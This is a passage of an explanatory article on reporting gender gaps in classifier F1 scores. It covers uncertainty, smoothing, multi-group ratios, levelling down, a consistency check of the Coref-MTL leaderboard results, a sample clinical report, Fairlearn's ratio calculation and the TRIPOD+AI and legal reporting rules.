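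Briscoe and colleagues derive the test for accuracy, recall, precision and similar measures, but not for F1. The test extends easily to F1 because F1 always rises and falls with J, and J has the same form as recall once false positives and false negatives are merged into one count.

The test's main weakness is that it treats the reference group's rates as exact. In the hiring example, J is 0.60 for women and 0.72 for men. If 0.72 were exact, the women's score would be in the lowest 1% of expected results, which would look like strong evidence of a gap. But 0.72 is an estimate from 200 men, and a comparison that accounts for its uncertainty gives an unconvincing p-value of 0.08. Briscoe and colleagues leave this to future work.

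### Smoothing can hide a gap

Briscoe and colleagues also propose a correction, cross-prior smoothing. It adds λ imaginary people to the small group and divides them among the four counts in the same proportions as the reference group. Here is what happens to 20 women with the hiring program's usual error rates if the 200 men are the reference group:

| | No smoothing | λ = 10 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
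| True positives | 6 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| False negatives | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| False positives | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Women's F1 | 0.750 | 0.780 | 0.795 |
| F/M ratio | 0.896 | 0.932 | 0.950 |

Smoothing makes the score less erratic and almost never leaves it undefined. Briscoe and colleagues tested it on COMPAS and the US survey data. They drew random samples of 5 to 150 people from ten groups, a million for each size and group, and compared the sample scores with the full group's score. The smoothed scores had a lower average squared error for all 15 measures tested, including F1. Values of λ between 5 and 20 worked well, while values of 40 or more tended to do worse than 10. Adding 1 to every count, a simpler kind of smoothing, sometimes increased the error.

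They recommend a reference group of at least 100 people, because small reference groups have the same small-sample distortion that the method is meant to fix. In their experiments, this distortion was considerable below 50 people and negligible at around 100.

The last row of the table shows why smoothing is a problem for fairness testing. It moves the women's score toward the men's whether or not the gap is real. Under the paper's formula, each count's share of the total moves, on average, a fraction λ/(n+λ) of the way from the group's true value to the reference value. That fraction is one third for 20 women and λ = 10, and 80% for 5 women and λ = 20.

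Briscoe and colleagues write that the method does not compromise the assessment of bias, but their experiments don't establish this. They measured how close each group's smoothed score came to its true score. A method can do well on that measure while shrinking every real gap between groups, if it reduces random error by more than the distortion it adds. The smoothed score may be the better estimate of how well the program works for a small group, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the program works as well for that group as for others.

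### Many groups at once

Chance alone pushes the max-min ratio (the highest group score divided by the lowest) above 1, and the ratio grows with the number of groups. If a classifier is exactly 80% accurate for every group, and each group has 50 people, the ratio will average roughly 1.1 with two groups, 1.25 with ten and 1.4 with a hundred. The F/M ratio largely avoids this problem because chance can move it either above or below 1.

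Lum and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 5,000 simulated people, divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. They spaced the groups' true scores evenly from a minimum to 0.9, and tried several minimums, including 0.9, which makes all groups equal. On average over 1,000 simulations, the max-min ratio and five other summaries exaggerated the disparity. A company that compared its program's results by age and by language could wrongly conclude that language was the bigger problem, just because its data contain more languages than age groups.

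The bootstrap doesn't fix this. Lum and colleagues examined the problem for the variance of scores between groups, because that variance can be corrected exactly. With 100 groups of 50 people each and a true accuracy of 0.8 in every group, the true variance between groups is zero, but sampling error produces a variance of 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. Subtracting an estimate of this amount makes the result right on average.

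Bootstrap samples, however, contain sampling error from both the original data and the resampling, so their variance is about 0.0064, and subtracting 0.0032 removes only half of it. Lum and colleagues therefore propose a "double-corrected" estimator that subtracts the error variance from both sources. They ran 1,000 simulations in each of four situations, all with 100 groups and 5,000 people, and counted how often the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance.

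| True scores | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.8 | all 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All 0.8 | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | all 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups had equal scores, the ordinary intervals were wrong every time, so an auditor who relied on them would have found a statistically significant disparity where none existed.

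Lum and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify high earners in the Adult data and compared its recall across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by both race and age. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both, so the data were compatible with equal recall. Only 0.1% of the test set, about 15 people, were over 85, and recall for that group depends only on the high earners among them.

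### Rare classes

As that example shows, a test set can be large overall and still contain very few of the cases that matter. *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?* (Lovell, Capra and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about rare classes. When a class has few examples, it is very uncertain how well a classifier detects it, however large the rest of the test set is. The Poznan study of class balance found much the same for gaps between groups.

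A study of online teaching shows how unreliable a ratio can be in this situation. In *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-Task Model*, Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues (2025) trained models to rate students' engagement from webcam images, on a scale from 0 (very low) to 3 (very high). Levels 0 and 1 together make up 6% of the data, and there are 2.3 male examples for every female one. The researchers compared an ordinary model with one trained to rely less on gender. The ratios below are calculated from the two models' F1 scores.

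| Engagement level | Female F1, ordinary | Male F1, ordinary | F/M ratio | Female F1, adjusted | Male F1, adjusted | F/M ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.0276 | 0.0850 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.4616 | 0.6797 | 0.68 | 0.4968 | 0.6600 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.4998 | 0.2770 | 1.80 | 0.3681 | 0.2867 | 1.28 |

At levels 2 and 3, which contain 94% of the data, the adjustment moved the ratio closer to 1. At level 1, the ordinary model never identified an example correctly for either gender, so both F1 scores were zero and the ratio was undefined. The adjusted model identified a few examples correctly for each gender, which raised both F1 scores slightly but produced a ratio of 0.32, which looks like the worst disparity in the table. Thiering and colleagues were surprised that the disparity, as measured with the fairness toolkit Fairlearn,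 had grown at some levels. At level 1, it grew only because the scores were no longer both zero.

The 0.32 is also very uncertain. The paper doesn't list the counts, but 2 true positives and 141 errors would give the female F1 of 0.0276. Correcting one missed example would then raise the score to 0.041 and the ratio to 0.48. Even if the male score were exact, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.08 to 1.26, and the formula for that interval is only a rough guide with so few true positives. More level 1 examples would narrow the interval, but they are hard to find. When Thiering and colleagues built a test set with equal numbers for each gender and level, it had only 168 images, or 21 per combination, because some combinations were so rare.

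## How should the ratio be reported beside overall accuracy?

Overall accuracy and the group ratio can each look good when a classifier serves some people badly, so a report needs both, along with each group's score. Suppose a test set has 900 men and 100 women, and a classifier correctly classifies 855 of the men (0.95) and 75 of the women (0.75). Its overall accuracy is 930/1,000 = 0.93, but the ratio of women's accuracy to men's is only 0.79. Even if it got half of the women wrong, its overall accuracy would be 0.905.

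The ratio has a different weakness, because it doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Here is the same program, A, next to two others tested on the same people:

| Program | Women's accuracy | Men's accuracy | Overall accuracy | Women/men ratio | Lowest group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.930 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

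Classifier A has the best overall accuracy, B has the best ratio, and C has the highest score for its lower-scoring group. B is worse than C for both women and men, so nobody would gain if a company chose B for its perfect ratio.

Overall accuracy also depends on who is in the test set. If half of the people in it were women, C would have the highest overall accuracy (0.875, against 0.85 for A).

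A reader who knows the groups' shares can calculate the two group scores from overall accuracy and the ratio. For A, the men's accuracy is 0.93/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.79) = 0.95. This is impossible for F1 without the counts, because each group's weight in the overall score depends partly on the program's predictions. Readers can compare the groups much more easily if the report gives both scores.

### Levelling down

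Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to mean making results more equal by making them worse for the better-off group, without any benefit to the other group. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Its developers can raise recall for Black patients by flagging more borderline cases among them, but this also produces some false alarms. Once more false alarms would be unacceptable, the developers can still close the rest of the gap by flagging fewer white patients. Recall is then equal, but the system misses more cancers in white patients and finds no more in Black patients.

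This can happen without anybody intending it. A requirement of equal recall doesn't specify how high recall should be, so developers usually pick the equal solution with the highest accuracy. Suppose a screening program finds 80 of 100 ill women and 90 of 100 ill men. There are two ways to make the recall ratio 1:

| Change to the program | Missed illnesses | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
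| Flag 70 more women, 10 of them ill | −10 | +60 | +50 |
| Stop flagging 18 men, 10 of them ill | +10 | −8 | +2 |

The second change reduces accuracy far less, so a method that maximizes accuracy will select it. But it leaves ten more men with an undetected illness without helping any women.

To see how common this is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from Fairlearn and AIF360. In both, the code reduced the gap partly by raising the disadvantaged group's rate and partly by lowering the advantaged group's. They concede that this doesn't prove levelling down, because the gain might have required the loss. They also describe an analysis by Zietlow and colleagues of fairness methods in computer vision, most of which lowered average recall for every group. A report that gives only the gap or the ratio would make all of these results look like improvements.

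Some losses for the better-off group are unavoidable. If a company has 50 interviews to offer, it can't interview more women without interviewing fewer men. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that aren't needed for the other group to gain. They accept using a disparity measure as a warning sign, but are concerned about using it to choose which model to deploy.

The choice of what to report reflects an old philosophical dispute about equality. A strict egalitarian values equality for its own sake and so sees something good in levelling down, even when it benefits nobody. The ratio suits this view. On a "maximin" view, inequality is acceptable as long as it benefits the worst off, so the lowest group score is a better fit. On a "sufficientarian" view, everybody should have enough, so a report would have to state a minimum and whether each group reaches it. Mittelstadt and colleagues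 propose training models to meet such minimums, for example a recall of at least 0.85 for every group.

The lowest group score is a useful companion to the ratio, but it ignores everyone outside the lowest group. It is 0.80 whether two groups score 0.80 and 0.80 or 0.80 and 0.95. With many small groups, the lowest score is also likely to be too low, since some group will score low by chance.

### Why pooled F1 lies between the group scores

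Readers can also use the overall F1 to catch mistakes in a published table. Pooled F1, computed from the summed counts of all groups, always falls between the lower and higher group scores.

To prove this for two groups, let B = 2TP + FP + FN, the denominator of F1. Within each group, 2TP = B × F1. Adding up the counts therefore gives

pooled F1 = (B female × F1 female + B male × F1 male) / (B female + B male)

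Pooled F1 is a weighted average of the two group scores with nonnegative weights, so it must lie between them. In the hiring example, B is 160 for women and 172 for men, so pooled F1 is (120 + 144)/332 = 0.795, which is between 0.750 for women and 0.837 for men.

B is also the number of actual positives plus the number of predicted positives, so a group counts for more in pooled F1 if it has more actual positives or if the program flags more of its members.

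By the same argument, overall accuracy, precision and recall must lie between the values for women and men. This doesn't hold for macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for both women and men, and 10% of 1,000 women and 90% of 1,000 men are positive. Macro-F1 is 0.66 for each group but 0.80 for the two together. Readers need to know which kind of F1 a table reports before they can check it this way.

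### A published row that fails the check

HyperAI's *Coreference Resolution On Gap 1*, an online leaderboard for the GAP pronoun corpus, lists the program Coref-MTL with a feminine F1 of 92.45, a masculine F1 of 92.65 and an overall F1 of 92.72. The overall score is higher than both group scores, so the three numbers can't all come from one set of counts.

Leaderboards contain copying errors, so it helps to check the original paper, which in this case gives the same numbers. Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced Coref-MTL in *A Multi-task Learning Model for Gold-two-mention Co-reference Resolution*. The model learns to spot the names in a passage while learning to link the pronoun to one of them. They compare it with two of Attree's models from the 2019 competition: ProBERT, which uses BERT alone, and GREP, which adds the output of older programs. The last column below is calculated from the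 reported scores.

| Program | Masculine F1 | Feminine F1 | Overall F1 | Halfway between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProBERT | 90.80 | 88.60 | 89.70 | 89.70 |
| GREP | 94.00 | 91.10 | 92.50 | 92.55 |
| Coref-MTL | 92.65 | 92.45 | 92.72 | 92.55 |

The masculine and feminine halves of GAP are the same size, so the overall score should be close to halfway between the masculine and feminine scores. It is for the first two programs, but for Coref-MTL it is too high. Rounding can't explain this, because the unrounded overall score would be at least 92.715 and the unrounded masculine score at most 92.655. A third group can't explain it either, since every GAP passage has a masculine or a feminine pronoun.

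The paper's ratio doesn't fit exactly either. It is listed as 99.76%, but 92.45/92.65 is 99.78%, and no unrounded scores that match the table give less than 99.77%. (The leaderboard has 0.99, apparently because somebody cut off the digits instead of rounding to 1.00.)

Both discrepancies are tiny. The overall score exceeds the masculine one by 0.07 points, which is about two answers out of 4,000. The columns may come from different training runs, or the cause may be a typing error or an unusual averaging rule. Baygin and colleagues caution that inconsistent scores don't show an error in the underlying experiment. When the numbers of positives and negatives are known, they recommend a stronger check, which lists every possible confusion matrix and looks for one that reproduces all the reported scores. Free software called mlscorecheck can run this check.

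The discrepancy still matters because Liu and colleagues conclude that Coref-MTL beats the earlier models on both overall F1 and the ratio. If its overall F1 is really about 92.55, its lead over GREP shrinks from 0.22 points to almost nothing.

The group scores are more informative. Coref-MTL scores 1.35 points higher than GREP on feminine pronouns and 1.35 points lower on masculine ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the better ratio to the improvement on feminine pronouns, but about half of the ratio's increase comes from the lower masculine score. With 1,000 passages per gender, either change may be partly due to chance. The lower masculine score isn't necessarily levelling down, because the two programs have different designs and nobody lowered it to equalize the results. But a reader who saw only the ratio rise from 0.97 to nearly 1 wouldn't know that the masculine score had fallen.

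Tracing the numbers also shows that HyperAI's leaderboard lists GREP's scores under the name ProBERT, which makes ProBERT look almost three points better than it is. The numbers in that row are consistent with each other, so a row can pass the check and still be wrong.

### A minimal report

Suppose a clinic tests a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs, using one photograph each from 400 women and 600 men. A minimal report would contain the following:

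| Item | Result | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive class | "Has the disease" | Swapping the classes changes F1 and can reverse the ratio |
| Averaging rule | F1 for the positive class; overall F1 from summed counts | Macro-F1 would give other numbers |
| TP, FN, FP, TN | Women: 60, 20, 24, 296. Men: 126, 24, 36, 414 | Readers can recompute everything else |
| Prevalence | Women 0.20, men 0.25 | F1 depends on it even when error rates are equal |
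| Recall | Women 0.750, men 0.840 | Missed cases may do the most harm |
| Precision | Women 0.714, men 0.778 | Doctors need to know how far to trust a positive result |
| F1 | Women 0.732, men 0.808 | The ratio doesn't show how good the scores are |
| F/M F1 ratio | 0.906 | It gives the relative gap, and the label shows which group is on top |
| Difference in F1, women minus men | −0.076 | It gives the gap in points |
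| 95% interval | Ratio: 0.80 to 1.02. Difference: −0.17 to 0.01 | Another 1,000 patients would give different scores |
| Overall F1 | 0.782 | It summarizes the whole test and must lie between the group scores |

The interval comes from the formula in the section on sample size, and treats the patients as independent.

The counts take up one row and are probably the most valuable item, because readers can use them to answer questions that the clinic didn't think of. For example, the disease is rarer among the women in the test, which lowers their F1. If their prevalence were 0.25, like the men's, and their error rates stayed the same, their F1 would be 0.76 and the ratio 0.94, so prevalence accounts for about a third of the gap.

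Reporting both the ratio and the difference makes sense, because researchers disagree about which is better and including both takes only one extra line. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) conclude that ratios are preferable unless the application gives a reason to use differences, but Brzezinski and colleagues disagree.

The checklist by Baygin and colleagues isn't specifically about groups, but a full report should include two more items from it. The first is the threshold, which is the score a case needs to be flagged, and how the developers chose it. In one example that Baygin and colleagues constructed, five thresholds applied to the same scores give a recall between 0.78 and 0.95 and an F1 between 0.515 and 0.738, so a developer could change the F/M ratio without retraining the classifier. The second is the software and its settings, because some programs replace an undefined precision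 with 0 and others with 1, which can matter a lot in a small group.

Read aloud, the clinic's results might sound like this:

"On photographs of 1,000 patients, the program had an F1 of 0.78 overall, 0.73 for women and 0.81 for men. The female-to-male ratio was 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.02. The program missed 25% of the women who had the disease and 16% of the men, and it wrongly flagged about 8% of healthy patients in each group. The test was too small to show whether the F1 scores really differ, and its results can't explain why they might."

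The same counts could also be summarized in a much more flattering way. Accuracy is 0.890 for women and 0.900 for men, a ratio of 0.99, so the clinic could truthfully write that the program is 90% accurate and works almost equally well for both. Accuracy is high because most of the patients are healthy and the program is usually right about healthy people. That summary would omit the fact that the program misses a quarter of the women who are ill.

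### What Fairlearn calculates

A developer can get most of this report from existing software. Fairlearn's main reporting tool, MetricFrame, calculates any score, including F1, for each group and for everyone together. It also gives the lowest and highest group scores, the largest difference and a ratio.

That ratio is always the lowest score divided by the highest. In an example from the documentation, the selection rate is 0.8 for women and 0.4 for men, so the ratio is 0.5. The female-to-male ratio would be 2. An optional setting compares each group with the overall score instead of the other group. For the eye-disease program, this setting changes the ratio from 0.91 to 0.94, so a report should mention which comparison the developer used.

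Fairlearn can calculate group sizes and confidence intervals but doesn't require either. Its *v0.10.0* release added bootstrap intervals, so Lum and colleagues' 2022 criticism that it gave no measure of uncertainty is out of date. The intervals are off by default, although *Confidence Interval Estimation*, a section of Fairlearn's user guide, advises readers to be suspicious of any real-world measurement that comes without one.

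The intervals for the ratio can mislead, though. Fairlearn divides the lower score by the higher in each bootstrap sample, regardless of which group scored higher, so any female-to-male ratio above 1 is turned into one below 1. The interval will therefore almost always lie entirely below 1, even if the groups' true scores are equal. To test whether an F/M ratio differs from 1, an analyst should divide the female score by the male score in every bootstrap sample, whichever is larger.

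### What reporting rules ask for

Medical researchers have more detailed guidance. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or a future illness. It replaces a 2015 version and covers both traditional statistics and machine learning. The checklist calls for performance to be reported with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups, along with the number of participants and outcome events (people who had the illness, for instance) in each analysis.

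*TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) adds that authors should justify the size of the test data, even if they used all the data they had. They should also explain how they chose any threshold and report whether they established the outcome the same way in each group. The last item helps readers judge whether the labels are equally reliable for women and men.

The guidance sets no minimum sample size or acceptable gap, and it doesn't prescribe F1 or a group ratio. Studies following the expanded checklist should report at least two other kinds of measure: discrimination (how well the model separates people with and without the outcome) and calibration (whether the predicted risks match the actual frequencies). A study could follow the guidance without reporting a group ratio, and its readers would still have most of what they need to compare the groups.

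Laws tend to be vaguer. The EU's AI Act requires the documentation for a high-risk system to include its performance for the specific groups of people it is meant for, but the Act doesn't define bias or fairness. Barr and colleagues complain in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* that the requirement is not specific and gives developers little practical guidance.

New York City has more detailed rules for auditing automated hiring tools, though according to Barr and colleagues, those rules don't define bias either. The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio, another name for the selection-rate ratio. The eye-disease program flags 21% of women and 27% of men, so its impact ratio would be 0.78. Much of that gap arises because the disease is less common among the women.

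An impact ratio should also be reported with counts and a confidence interval. Suppose one hiring tool selects 8 of 20 women and 10 of 20 men, and another selects 800 of 2,000 women and 1,000 of 2,000 men. Both have an impact ratio of 0.80, but the 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 1.60 for the first tool and from 0.75 to 0.86 for the second. Only the second result is good evidence that the tool selects women less often than men.
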